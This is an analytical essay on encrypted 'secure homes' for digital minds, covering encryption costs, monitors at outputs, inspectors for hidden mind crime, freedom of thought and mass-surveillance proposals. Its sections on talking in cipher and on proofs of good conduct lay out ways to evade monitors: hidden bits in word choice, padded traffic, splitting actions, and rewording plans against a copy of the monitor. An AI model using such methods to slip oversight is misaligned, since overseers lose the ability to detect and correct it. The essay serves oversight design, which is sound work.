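Christiano guessed that obfuscation makes a program about ten billion times slower, and that homomorphic encryption would eventually make one 100 to 1,000 times slower. With enough research, the whole home might run at half the normal speed, though Christiano thought a final slowdown of 10 or 10,000 times was also plausible.

The nearest thing to a test so far is running a language model on encrypted text. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports running 128 encrypted tokens through Llama-3-8B, a small model with eight billion parameters, in 94.5 seconds on one H100 chip. Without encryption the chip would need perhaps 5 to 10 milliseconds, mostly to read the parameters from memory, so encryption makes the run roughly 10,000 to 20,000 times slower. Eight chips cut the time to 25.3 seconds but use more than twice as much chip time in total.

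Suppose a computer could run a digital person at 1,000 times human speed without encryption.

| Slowdown | Basis for the figure | Resulting speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Christiano's hopeful case | 500 times human speed |
| 100 to 1,000 | Christiano's long-run guess for homomorphic encryption | 1 to 10 times human speed |
| 10,000 | Low end of the estimate from the 2026 experiment | A tenth of human speed |
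| 10 billion | Christiano's guess for obfuscating everything | One second of thought takes 116 days |

A digital person would probably do worse than the third row. The experiment encrypts the text but leaves the model's parameters readable. A person's equivalent of parameters is the wiring of their brain, which is much of what they would want to hide. The experiment also omits proofs that the computer ran the right program. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes an honest server. Its system took 366.4 seconds for the same model and length of text, compared with 1,652 seconds for an older method on the same hardware.

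Encryption also greatly increases memory use. *Rosemary* (2026), a paper on hardware for encrypted computing, reports an overhead of 1,000 to 100,000 times. Llama-3-8B can need about 112 terabytes when encrypted, compared with 16 gigabytes for its ordinary parameters.

Obfuscation is much further behind. Schneier (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, wrote that simple calculations would take multiple days. According to Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, obfuscating a circuit with a 4-bit input can now take over six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. Such a circuit has only 16 possible inputs, so a list of 16 answers could replace it. The six-hour figure doesn't test Christiano's ten-billion guess, because it measures the time taken to prepare the program, not to run it.

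The controller would also need far more than 4 bits of input. Sora and Enrico say the proofs it would have to read are larger than 10 kilobytes, or 80,000 bits. PSE, the Ethereum Foundation group that hosts the project, gives a 2026 roadmap in *Machina iO* that aims for at least 64 bits of input and is marked 10% complete.

Theory has improved faster than practice. By one early estimate, doubling the size of a program made its obfuscated version about 1,900 times larger. Later work reduced this to 32 times. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) cites a recent method whose computing demands grow almost in proportion to the program's size, and an accompanying proof. *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO* (Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) shows how to obfuscate programs with inputs of unlimited length under weaker assumptions than before. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park,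 2025) estimates that its method makes one major bottleneck at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster, but still calls obfuscation "far from practical" because another part of the calculation now requires most of the computing.

Christiano expects that secure homes will become affordable for some digital people but never for most. A digital person living in one would also think more slowly than an unencrypted rival on the same hardware, and so would be easier to supervise.

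### What stays visible from outside

Encryption hides what happens in the home but not everything that enters or leaves it. Fan and colleagues treat input length and running time as public, and they don't protect against leaks through side channels or memory access patterns. A digital person who works and trades would also make payments and operate machines. An overseer could put a trusted monitor at each point where these actions leave the home.

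| Boundary | What a monitor could judge | What it couldn't judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | Whether a readable message contains threats, fraud or dangerous instructions | Messages in cipher, or how the person reacts |
| Outputs | Whether readable speech or code is harmful | Messages in cipher, or whether a promise is sincere |
| Timing | When the person is active, and whether two people act in step | Why they act then, or what a delay might signal |
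| Energy and computing | How much is running, and whether it suddenly grows | What is running |
| Payments | Who paid whom, how much, and whether the seller deals in dangerous goods | What the buyer wants the goods for |
| Commands to machines | Whether a command is dangerous in itself | A plan spread over many harmless commands |

A power meter would reveal less about an encrypted digital person than about an ordinary program. An ordinary program does different work depending on its data, so its power use can reveal the data. Under homomorphic encryption, the data stays encrypted while the program runs, so the program has to perform the same operations whatever the person is thinking.

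An overseer can use the electricity meter to estimate an upper limit on what could be running. Suppose emulating a brain in real time takes 10¹⁵ operations a second and encryption multiplies this by 10,000. A data centre that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second could then run one person at a tenth of human speed, or ten people at a hundredth. The overseer couldn't tell which from the meter reading. An encryption method that needed fewer operations would raise the limit without changing the reading.

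The best place for a monitor is where machines receive their commands. A person can encrypt a letter, but a DNA synthesiser needs instructions in a form it can carry out, so a monitor at the machine can read them and block them before synthesis begins. It could compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens. Computers are an important exception, because the monitor can read a command to rent one, but the program the person then loads may be encrypted.

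These monitors would work better if they shared their records. A payment to a chemical supplier and a command to a laboratory robot may each look ordinary until someone sees them together. The monitors also need to cover human helpers, because a digital person who can't get a command past the monitor might pay someone to do the work by hand.

### Two people who talk in cipher

Suppose two encrypted people, Ana and Ben, agree on a key and exchange private messages, as Christiano's home would allow. A monitor on the line can see that Ana sent 4,000 bytes at noon and Ben sent 900 back, but not whether they are planning a party or a robbery. The overseer can forbid private speech, allow it and watch only the traffic, or ignore speech and review physical actions.

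To enforce a ban, the monitor would deliver only messages it could read. Patients couldn't write privately to their doctors, and whoever ran the monitor would have enormous power. Some hidden messages would still get through. Ana can write "big" or "large" in an ordinary sentence, and Ben can read the choice as a 0 or a 1. If they exchange 1,000 sentences a day, they can pass 1,000 hidden bits, which is about 20 words. At a thousand times human speed they could pass 20,000 words a day, and at a tenth of human speed, two. The monitor could destroy most of these signals by rewording every message before delivering it, but people would then lose much of what they enjoy in a friend's letters.

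If the overseer allows encrypted messages but records the traffic, a burst of messages before a robbery might be a useful clue. But Ana and Ben can hide the burst by sending the same number of bytes every hour, filling the gaps with random data. Traffic records would therefore work best against people who aren't trying very hard to hide.

Reviewing only physical actions lets Ana and Ben speak freely but gives the overseer much less warning. At a thousand times human speed, they could spend a year planning in under nine hours, and the monitor would see nothing until their first payment or command. They could also divide the work so that each action looks harmless. Suppose a scheme takes five actions, each with an independent chance of being flagged. If Ana does all five and that chance is 30%, the monitor has an 83% chance of flagging at least one. If splitting the work cuts the chance for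 each action to 2%, the chance of flagging at least one falls to about 10%.

Some speech, such as blackmail, is harmful without any physical action. If Ana threatens Ben, he can decrypt the message and show it to the overseer. But he has no reason to report a message that helps them both.

For most conversations, the best choice seems to be reviewing physical actions, with some help from traffic records. A ban would destroy much of the privacy the home exists to provide, and it would still be incomplete. The case for a ban is stronger when one message could lead to catastrophe, for instance if Ben has an unmonitored laboratory and lacks only the recipe for a pathogen.

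### Proofs of good conduct

Ana could also offer evidence about herself without giving the overseer access to her mind. If she wanted a laboratory robot to mix some chemicals, she could send the command with a zero-knowledge proof that a monitor program chosen by the overseer had read her plans and approved them. The overseer would learn the verdict but not the plans. Simpler proofs might show that the money for a purchase came from her wages, or that she had stayed within a limit on computing.

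A proof that the monitor passed the plans is only as reliable as the monitor. It could be less reliable than an ordinary review, because Ana can privately reword a harmful plan until it passes. If the monitor misses 1% of harmful plans and each rewording gives her an independent chance, she has a 95% chance of getting a pass within 300 attempts. The overseer could require a device that counts her attempts, but if she has a copy of the monitor, she can practise on that first. She can't practise privately against a monitor that the overseer keeps secret and runs at the robot.

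Ana could also write a harmless plan for the monitor and keep the real one in her head. To rule this out, the proof would have to cover her whole mind, and the monitor would have to find a harmful intention in a simulated brain. Overseers review actions because reading internals in this way is so difficult.

The monitor could at least read inside the encryption. In *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption*, Aaronson recounts a story by the physicist Daniel Gottesman in which Alice has some encrypted emails and the public encryption key, but not the decryption key. She uploads her mind to a computer, encrypts it with the public key and reads the emails from inside. But she can't feasibly bring out what she has learned, because everything she writes there is encrypted too. A monitor inside Ana's encryption would have the same problem,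 so someone with the decryption key would have to decrypt and release its verdict.

Functional encryption could release only the verdict, because it allows a key that reveals the result of one chosen calculation on encrypted data and nothing else. PSE published a series in May 2026 on such keys for homomorphic encryption. Ana and Ben could use such a key to show that their conversation had passed an agreed test.

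Ana and Ben could still hide a second cipher under the first, so the test would have to fail any message it couldn't read. That is close to a ban on private speech, except that no human reads the messages. If the test flagged a message, nobody could check for a false alarm unless Ana or Ben agreed to open it.

### Whether an outsider could tell that anyone is there

Before switching off an encrypted program, an overseer might want to know whether it contains a conscious mind. *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* (jessicata, 2025) suggests that examining the hardware might not settle this.

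The argument's premise is that a program on an ordinary computer can be conscious. If someone encrypts the program and keeps the key beside the machine, they have only added a layer of translation, so they can still recover everything the conscious program would have produced. Moving the key a centimetre away shouldn't end the consciousness, and neither should repeating that move until the key is a light year away. Destroying the distant key shouldn't end it, because nothing changes at the machine. The result is a conscious mind whose beliefs nobody could feasibly work out, even from a complete description of the machine's physical state.

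This argument concerns what the mind contains, but an overseer may be able to detect a mind without reading it. Homomorphic encryption normally hides the data but not the program. Christiano accepts that outsiders may learn that the computer is simulating a brain, as long as they can't read the brain's state. An overseer who thinks brain simulations are conscious would then conclude that this one was. The owner could prevent this by running a general-purpose interpreter and encrypting the brain program as part of its data. Outsiders then couldn't tell whether the computer was simulating a brain or the weather, but this would take more computation.

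jessicata goes on to argue that such a mind would show that there is more to reality than physics, or more to the mind than reality. Readers of *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* raised several objections. One compares the mind to a rainbow. The state of the air and light determines how a rainbow looks, even if nobody can compute its appearance efficiently, so an outsider's difficulty doesn't show that anything lies beyond physics. That seems a good reply to the larger conclusion, but it doesn't help an overseer who has to decide whether to switch off the machine.

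Another reader asks whether any string of bits would count as any mind if decoded the right way, which would make it pointless to ask whether a particular computer contains a mind. jessicata points this reader to philosophers' answers, one of which counts only computationally realistic ways of decoding. A different reader asks about a computation that two keys decode in two different ways, and jessicata suggests that almost all short keys would turn the data into noise. A 10,000-bit key has only 2 to the power of 10,000 possible values, while a terabyte of data has about 2 to the power of eight trillion possible contents. Someone who finds a short key that reveals a coherent mind has therefore almost certainly found something that was already in the data. This helps only if the key still exists and someone can find it.

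A third objection is that brains are in effect already encrypted, since nobody can read a person's beliefs from the wiring of their neurons. People recognise other minds mostly by interacting with them, and a monitor at the home's outputs could do so by starting a conversation. Sensible answers would be good evidence of intelligence but weaker evidence of consciousness, since language models can give them too. Silence wouldn't show that the home was empty, because the occupant can ignore every message.

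## Harm inside a mind and Bostrom and Shulman's case for inspection

Suppose Ana gets hold of a copy of somebody's mind and torments it for a year in her encrypted home. She tells nobody, buys nothing and operates no machines. Even perfect monitors at every point where her actions leave the home would find nothing wrong. This is the most serious objection to judging digital people only by what they do.

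### How a mind could contain a victim

Mind crime, as Bostrom calls it, doesn't require cruelty. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes four ways an AI system could commit it by accident:

- To predict what people will do, the system may build models of them so detailed that the models are people too.
- It may imagine alien civilisations in the same detail.
- One of its parts, such as a program that allocates memory, may work best as a self-aware agent.
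- While deciding how to redesign itself, it may run and delete many conscious versions of itself.

A model of a person can be a victim if it is conscious, even if it is not an accurate copy. A powerful system might model minds while doing ordinary work, since even reading the instructions for a toaster involves working out what the writer meant. It might also consider many possibilities for each person it models, and so create far more victims than there are people. Arbital accepts that an advanced system may find methods that need less computation and never simulate anyone in full, but nobody yet knows how much detail is enough to make a model conscious.

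An overseer who only watched how much computing Ana's home uses could easily miss a victim inside it. According to *Secure homes for digital people*, a home could use teraflops of computing (trillions of operations a second) without adding much to the cost of running its occupant. If a brain takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, as in the earlier example, one teraflop would add 0.1% to the load and run a victim's brain at a thousandth of normal speed, so the victim would live through about 86 seconds a day. If Ana paused herself and gave the victim her share of the computing, the victim could run at full speed with no increase in the load.

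### The case for looking inside

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest that regulators may need to monitor and restrict harms that happen entirely within an AI's private thoughts. They reason that a being's moral status doesn't depend on what it is made of, so abuse inside a computer matters as much as abuse outside one. Anyone with a suitable computer could create a digital mind, imprison it, copy it against its will or kill it, and nobody else would know. They conclude that society has to be able to govern any hardware that could house such minds, including privately owned computers.

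Inspection could cover a lot of hardware. Bostrom and Shulman think significant consciousness requires significant computation, which would exempt a pocket calculator. But a modest computer with enough memory could run a mind slowly, so a rule based on speed alone would miss some victims.

Bostrom and Shulman compare the protection digital minds may need with child protection services. Parents have a great deal of authority and privacy at home, but most people accept that officials may enter to stop a parent from beating a child. *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* adds that digital minds may need more enforcement than children do. Most parents look after their children without the threat of legal action, while a company that makes digital minds has no parental instinct and may not realise that they matter morally.

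The comparison is a good argument that privacy shouldn't protect abusers, but it is less clear what it implies about how officials should look for abuse. Child protection officers rely heavily on teachers, doctors, neighbours and relatives to report signs of abuse, rather than searching every home. A mind in Ana's home has no teacher or doctor, so one could argue either that officials should wait for evidence, as they do with children, or that they shouldn't wait because no report will ever come.

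*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* objects that the list of propositions is too anthropomorphic. Its example is a political campaign that trains AI systems to post propaganda, which they keep doing after the election. For a mind shaped entirely by that task, being silenced might feel like being unable to breathe. An inspector might have little idea what hurts a mind like this, whereas a child protection officer knows roughly what hurts a child. One of the list's two authors replied that it was the outline of an abandoned book. He conceded that analogies probably work poorly here, but said that reasoning from first principles might be just as prone to error.

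### An inspector that forgets

Bostrom and Shulman think officials could search a private computer without learning anything they have no right to know. The officials would give a digital mind full access to the machine. It would look at everything, report whether a crime was taking place, and then lose its memories of the visit, which a human inspector can't do on demand. Its source code could be public, so that everyone could check how it worked.

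The visits would have to be frequent. A victim running at a thousand times human speed would live through 19 years in a week, and Ana could erase all trace of the victim before the next visit. The inspector would therefore need to stay in the home permanently or read a record of past computation that Ana couldn't alter.

Inspecting other minds for hidden torture might also wrong the AI that does it. Bostrom and Shulman argue that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should put it to work without that consent. An AI clever enough to recognise hidden torture might well be able to consent, and it might not want to spend its existence looking for it.

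Bostrom and Shulman add that wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide. This is a serious problem in a home like Ana's because an inspector with full access to the hardware would find only encrypted data. Ana would have to let the inspector in, or the law would have to require a way in before anyone could seal a home.

The encryption keeps outsiders out of Ana's mind. But *Secure homes for digital people* also gives the owner complete freedom to use the computers inside, and Ana decides what leaves, so her victim can't call for help. The encryption doesn't protect the victim, who has no keys.

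If many people moved into secure homes, fewer of them would become victims, because usable copies of them would be harder to steal. Bostrom and Shulman compare that kind of theft to kidnapping and human trafficking. Secure homes wouldn't help a person whom Ana creates inside hers, who never had a chance to secure a home of their own. So encryption could prevent a lot of abuse by outsiders while hiding abuse by occupants, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

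### Whose code is running

Publishing the inspector's code doesn't prove that the visitor is running it. A secure chip could sign a fingerprint of the program it loaded, and Ana could compare this with the fingerprint of the published version. She would then have to trust the chip's maker.

Public code is also less informative when the program is a mind. A neural network's code can be short, because most of the network's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that people can't interpret. Those numbers could contain a hidden tendency to report crimes in the homes of the government's opponents.

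Bostrom and Shulman discuss a similar danger with "treaty bots", AI systems that would enforce agreements between rivals. If the rivals built one together, the more skilful side might hide a flaw that the other couldn't find. They suggest that the less skilful side could design the bot and the more skilful side could inspect it. For home inspections, a body that represents the occupants could build the inspector and the government could check it. But this works only if that body can build an inspector good enough to find a well-hidden victim.

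The government also needs to know that the inspector is looking at the real home. *Security Is Not Enough* (Monteiro, 2026) describes a related flaw in software engineer Ray Ozzie's 2018 proposal to let police unlock a seized phone by getting its code with the manufacturer's help. The computer scientist Eran Tromer saw that a criminal could hand over a device that impersonated someone else's phone. The police would get the code for the other phone and type it into the fake, which would send it to the criminal. Ana could similarly show the inspector an innocent version of her home while the real one ran elsewhere.

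Planted test cases are one of the best ways to measure what a monitor misses, but a realistic test of whether an inspector can find a tortured mind requires a tortured mind. An imitation that feels nothing would not work, because a perfect inspector should let it pass.

Forgetting also makes mistakes hard to correct. If the inspector wrongly accused Ana, she couldn't ask it what it had seen. She could demand a second inspection, but another copy of the same inspector would probably make the same mistake.

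### What a yes or no can reveal

Suppose there are a million homes and 100 of them contain a victim. An honest and perfectly accurate verdict on one home would reveal very little on average, because the answer is nearly always no. With p as the share of homes that contain a victim, the average information in a verdict is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which comes to about 0.0015 bits.

Several yes-or-no answers can together reveal much more than one. Twenty answers, each splitting the remaining candidates in half, can pick out one person in a million, and 33 can pick out one in eight billion. If officials could change the definition of a crime between visits, they could ask whether Ana belonged to a banned party and then which of its members she knew. To prevent this, the law would have to fix the questions in advance and make them the same for everybody. A corrupt inspector could also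 signal through the timing of its answer. If it could choose any of 1,024 seconds in which to answer, it could pass on ten extra bits a visit. Requiring every inspector to answer at a set time would prevent this.

A "yes" leads to a much larger loss of privacy, because one bit can't rescue a victim or convict Ana, so somebody would have to open the home. If the inspector missed 1% of the homes with victims and falsely flagged 0.1% of the others, it would flag 99 homes with victims and about 1,000 without. About 91% of the people whose homes officials opened would be innocent. A second inspector from a different developer could cut the false flags from 1,000 to about one if its errors were independent of the first inspector's, but they probably wouldn't be.

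### Who decides what is a crime

An inspector has to decide who counts as a person before it can decide whether anyone is being abused. Bostrom and Shulman would let a digital actor who is doing well play a character in pain, but not through a kind of method acting that created an inner character who really suffered. An inspector would have to distinguish these cases using only the computation.

Arbital discusses a simpler test, called a nonperson predicate, which answers either "definitely not a person" or "don't know" about a program. It may answer "don't know" about any number of harmless programs, but it must never clear one that is a person. A test that always answered "don't know" would meet this standard and be useless, but a much more useful test is hard to build. The test can't clear every program that simulates gravity, for example, because a complicated enough system of orbiting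 bodies could work as a computer, and that computer could run a person.

An inspector that can only report yes or no has to pick one even when it doesn't know. Reporting yes may lead officials to open a great many innocent homes, while reporting no may leave victims behind. A commenter on Arbital also points out that analysing a complicated program closely enough could itself create a person, so the inspector might commit the very crime it is looking for.

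Even a good definition might be broadened later. Bostrom and Shulman mention that laws on wages, workplace safety, gambling, prostitution and drugs might also need to apply inside computers once most people live there. Monteiro describes a similar worry about Apple's 2021 plan to check photos on customers' devices against known images of child sexual abuse. The system was supposed to act only after about 30 matches, but Apple could change that number, and critics feared that the search would expand to other material. Apple abandoned the plan. The inspector's search would be easier to expand, because the inspector could already read everything in the home.

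### A search that leaks nothing

Suppose all these problems were solved, and the inspector visited Ana, found nothing, and forgot her. Bostrom and Shulman's proposal seems to imply that her privacy is intact because nothing private reached the outside world. Monteiro argues that this view of privacy, as security against leaks and misuse, is incomplete.

Cryptographers have designed searches that reveal only what investigators are entitled to know. In a 2010 case, the FBI collected phone records covering about 150,000 people to find a robber whose phone had been near several banks. Researchers later worked out how a phone company could supply only the numbers that appeared on the list for every bank. This is a great improvement if leakage is the only concern.

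Apple's system had a similar design, and cryptographers praised it for revealing nothing about customers who fell below the threshold. Other security experts still objected that scanning everyone's private data without suspicion "crosses a red line". They didn't claim it was less secure than the usual scanning of photos on a company's servers, so their deepest objection must have been to something other than security. Monteiro suggests it matters that the search covers everyone, never stops, and takes place on a device central to private life. A mind is more private than a phone, so the objection should apply more strongly to the inspector.

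Monteiro deliberately offers no theory of what privacy is beyond security. The argument is therefore good evidence that a search can wrong someone even if nothing leaks, but it doesn't establish how serious that wrong is.

American courts have considered a similar question about drug-sniffing dogs. In 2005 the Supreme Court held that a dog sniffing a lawfully stopped car did not infringe any legitimate privacy interest, because the sniff could reveal only illegal drugs. In 2013 it held that bringing a dog to the front door of a house was a search, mainly because the police had intruded on private property. The inspector is like the dog because it reports only crime, but Ana's mind is surely more like a house than a car.

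A talk released by the University of Oxford argues that people should have a fundamental right to the privacy of their mental information, and draws on a definition of privacy as protection from unwanted access. By that definition, the inspector violates Ana's privacy as soon as it reads her thoughts, even if it later forgets them. The talk also distinguishes brain data from mental information. For example, a scan might show signs of schizophrenia without revealing anything the patient is thinking. An inspector could perhaps similarly count the minds in a home without reading them and leave if it found only one, though it would still need to look more closely at homes with guests.

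In the example, only one in every 10,000 homes that officials searched would contain a victim. People might accept that to end years of torture if they think a silent search is a minor wrong, but they might not if they think reading an innocent person's mind is among the worst things a government can do.

### Freedom of thought

Human rights law protects thought more strongly than most other things people do. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, lets governments restrict how people act on their beliefs, for example to protect public safety, but not what they believe. *Freedom of Thought*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports a UN special rapporteur's view that freedom of thought is an absolute right and covers thought on all matters. The rapporteur Shaheed's 2021 report, *Freedom of thought*, proposes that the right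 has four elements. Nobody may force people to reveal their thoughts, punish people for their thoughts or impermissibly alter those thoughts, and governments should create conditions in which people can think freely.

Because the right is absolute, nobody may weigh it against a victim's pain, so the question is whether tormenting someone inside your own mind counts as thought. If the treaty covers digital people at all, it should cover the victim too, and its Article 7 forbids torture. Governments can't suspend Article 7 or Article 18, even in an emergency. The more natural reading is that Article 18 protects what Ana believes, wants and imagines, and that another person isn't one of her beliefs, though the people who drafted it had no reason to consider a thought that could suffer.

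Philosophers of law disagree about why punishing thought is wrong in the first place. Mendlow, in *Why Is It Wrong To Punish Thought?* (2018), rejects the usual answers that thoughts are harmless, innocent or impossible to prove. A firm intention to kill can be as dangerous as reckless driving, for instance, and evidence can sometimes prove it. Mendlow's own argument has two premises:

1. A government may punish a type of wrong only if it may, in principle, use force to stop that wrong simply because it is wrong. The police may take illegal cigarettes out of a seller's hand, so the courts may punish the sale.
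2. A government may never forcibly change someone's mental state simply because that state is wrong. This would hold even for a perfect device that removed an intention to kill and did no other damage.

It follows that a government may not punish mere thoughts. Punishing them would be a way of controlling people's minds indirectly.

The second premise is much less plausible when the thought contains a victim. Officials could stop Ana's simulation, or move the victim somewhere safe, without changing anything Ana believes or wants. They would be doing so to rescue someone, and Mendlow accepts that a government may sometimes disrupt a mental state for reasons more urgent than its wrongness. Mendlow also cites Supreme Court decisions that let the government ban pornography made with real children, because making it harmed them, but struck down a ban on simulated child pornography that the government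 had defended by pointing to its effect on viewers. The reason for allowing the first ban also applies to a computer-generated person who can suffer.

The argument is harder to apply when the victim is part of how a mind thinks. If an AI system can understand its rival only by running a conscious model of the rival, then deleting the model alters the system's thinking. Wallace-Wolf (2021), in *Think Again*, argues that people have a fundamental moral interest in thinking, which includes believing and intending whatever they take to be warranted, even when they are mistaken. But a person can believe anything about a rival without running a conscious copy of them. An AI system that had to use a cruder model would lose something real, though that seems acceptable if it avoids creating victims. Bostrom and Shulman expect freedom of thought to need some adaptation for minds with superhuman abilities,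 much as campaign finance laws can limit what billionaires spend on political speech.

Mendlow's account is also open to dispute. *Brennan-Marquez on The Power to Punish* (Brennan-Marquez, 2019) accepts that the power to punish and the power to control are linked, but argues that the link runs the other way. If so, the ban on mind control can't explain the ban on punishing thought, although Wallace-Wolf's reason might. Existing law may not fully respect the ban on punishing thought. Mendlow's *Thoughts, Crimes, and Thought Crimes* takes seriously the complaint that some terrorism and hate crime laws punish people for their malevolent intentions, though purportedly for their conduct.

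None of this settles whether officials may look inside a mind to find out if there is a victim. Mendlow's right protects people from having their minds manipulated, and a government may question, follow and watch someone who intends a crime. An inspector that only reads wouldn't obviously violate that right. But Shaheed objects in his report to forced disclosure of thoughts, so Ana's best argument is against the search itself. If she is innocent, the inspector will have read everything in her mind to establish that.

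### Three ways to respond

A society could review only actions, inspect every home, or inspect a home only when there is specific evidence against its occupant. Suppose again that 100 homes in a million contain a victim and that the inspector has the same error rates. Suppose also that outward clues point to 1,000 homes, 10 of which contain victims.

| | Actions only | Every home | Specific suspicion |
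| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Homes inspected | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Homes with victims that the inspector flags | 0 | 99 | About 10 |
| Innocent homes that it flags | 0 | About 1,000 | About 1 |

Christiano (2018) worries that one person's share of the world's resources may eventually be enough to destroy it, and proposes the remedy in his title, *Surveil things, not people*. The best argument against also inspecting minds is that the power to read them may be more dangerous than the crimes it would uncover. A government that could inspect every mind could end dissent permanently, whereas nobody knows whether victims hidden inside minds would be common. Reviewing actions can also prevent some abuse by catching people who buy stolen copies of minds, but it does not help victims who are already inside one.

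Universal inspection is the only one of the three that could find victims who leave no outward trace. It also requires the most trust, because the inspector has to be honest, accurate and hard to repurpose, and any hidden flaw would affect the whole population at once.

Inspecting a mind only on suspicion limits the damage a bad inspector can do. Monteiro's survey of proposals for police access to encrypted data describes safeguards that could also apply to such inspections. The computer scientist Stefan Savage would require police to hold a phone for some time before they could open it, show legal authority, open one device at a time and let the owner know. Another design works only after a judge has approved the search and a notice has appeared in a public record. A third would make each decryption cost between $1,000 and $1 million, on top of a very large initial investment, so that police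 would have to choose their targets carefully.

These safeguards need access to every home, including those of people nobody suspects, and abusers would try to disable that access. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze found that users of the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government was promoting, could keep the encryption while defeating the government's access.

The bigger weakness is that accidental harm leaves fewer clues. An abuser might buy a stolen mind, sell recordings or boast to a guest who goes to the police. An AI system that creates victims by accident would do none of these things, and might not know that it had victims. For accidents, it might be better to examine how a type of mind models other people before anyone encrypts it. Regulators could do this once for each design, without reading anybody's thoughts, though it wouldn't stop Ana from writing a new program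 later.

For deliberate abuse, inspection on suspicion looks like the best of the three options as long as nobody has a proven inspector. Universal inspection would look better if hidden abuse turned out to be common. If 10,000 homes in a million had victims, instead of 100, it would flag 9,900 of those homes and only 990 innocent ones. About 91% of the flags would then be right, instead of 9%. Officials could try to estimate the true rate by inspecting a random sample of homes and having the inspectors report only a total. But as with rare misconduct in transcripts, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate could make the estimate badly wrong.

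## Reviewing the actions of a whole population

Monitoring everything that everyone does could one day cost less than 1% of world output. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gets this figure by supposing that the cost falls to about $140 per person per year. He doesn't break the $140 down, so it is better read as a price at which the system would become affordable than as an estimate of its actual cost.

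The share also depends on how one measures output. The world had about 7.7 billion people in 2019, so the total cost would have been about $1.08 trillion. World output that year was roughly $88 trillion at market exchange rates, which makes the share 1.2%. The share falls below 1% only after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries, which raises world output to about $130 trillion.

### A camera around every neck

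In Bostrom's thought experiment, the High-tech Panopticon, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, an officer at a monitoring station watches the feed and can ask the wearer for an explanation, or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them.

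As in an AI company, a cheap monitor reads everything and people look at what it flags. Bostrom writes that the stations would operate around the clock but doesn't say how many officers they would need. That number depends almost entirely on how many false alarms the monitor raises. Suppose an officer spends five minutes on each false alarm, works 2,000 hours a year and costs $20,000.

| False alarms per person | Officers needed for 8 billion people | Staff cost per person per year |
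| --- | --- | --- |
| One a week | 17 million | $43 |
| One a day | 122 million | $304 |
| Four a day | 487 million | $1,217 |

Even if the tags and computers were free, the $140 would cover only about three false alarms per person per week. In a footnote, Bostrom suggests sending each suspicious clip, with identities removed, to 100 random citizens, and passing it to the authorities if at least 10 of them want a closer look. But with one false alarm per person per week, everyone would have 100 clips a week to watch, which would take 50 minutes at 30 seconds each.

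The reason to consider something this drastic is that some future technology might make mass destruction easy. Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people today, might plausibly use such a weapon whatever the penalty. Because the threat of punishment wouldn't deter them, random checks like those nuclear inspectors use wouldn't help. Someone would have to intercept nearly every attempt before it succeeded.

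Bostrom doesn't recommend building the Panopticon. He leaves open whether such a technology exists to be discovered, says the details are "for illustration only", and doesn't judge whether more surveillance would be good overall. He also mentions milder measures, such as tagging only people on a list of special concern or monitoring certain biology laboratories more closely.

Critics object that a government with the power to prevent a catastrophe won't necessarily use it. Many governments still subsidise pollution, for example, though they could stop. A state that watched everyone would also want to stay in power, so it might crush dissent, hold back useful inventions, or build the weapons it denied to others. Critics add that vaccines and protective equipment could defend people against an engineered disease without surveillance.

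Defenders reply that the argument applies only to a technology that devastates civilisation by default, so a technology that vaccines could contain wouldn't qualify. They also think that unusually strong surveillance might be needed only for a limited period. They are right about what Bostrom claims, but this doesn't answer the critics' main point. Nobody has shown how to make a state give up the surveillance once the danger has passed, or how to recognise in advance a technology that nothing else could contain.

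The Panopticon would also make encryption largely useless to humans. As Bostrom notes, the authorities wouldn't need to break any ciphers, because the cameras would record whatever people typed or read. This method wouldn't work on a digital person in an encrypted home, because that person wouldn't type on a physical keyboard.

### Private messages in the EU

Automated review of a large population already exists in a narrower form. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo scan private messages in the EU for child sexual abuse material, according to Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. EU law protects the confidentiality of messages, so these companies, which scan voluntarily, need an exemption from it. The exemption lapsed, but in July 2026 the EU reinstated it until April 2028, according to Telecompaper's *EU reinstates ePrivacy derogation to allow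 online checks*.

How well this works depends on what the software looks for. For known images, which somebody has already confirmed as illegal and stored in a database, it only has to find a match. For new images, it has to judge what a picture shows. For grooming, where an adult approaches a child online to abuse them, it has to interpret a conversation.

Suppose a service carries a billion messages a day, of which 1,000 are illegal. Matching against known images, if it wrongly flagged one harmless message in 100 million, would give staff about 10 false alarms a day. A grooming detector that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 would give them about a million, along with at most 1,000 real cases. The accuracy of image matching is therefore little reassurance about the other searches.

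The evidence in the public debate is thin. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community, cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a child protection organisation, as saying that matching known images is effective and protects privacy. It also quotes a Spanish official as saying that Spanish groups had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. That shows that such material gets past a platform's checks, but calculating the miss rate would also require the number of videos the checks caught. A representative of Digitale Gesellschaft, a German civil liberties group, says that the European Commission's own assessment is inconclusive on whether mass scanning is proportionate.

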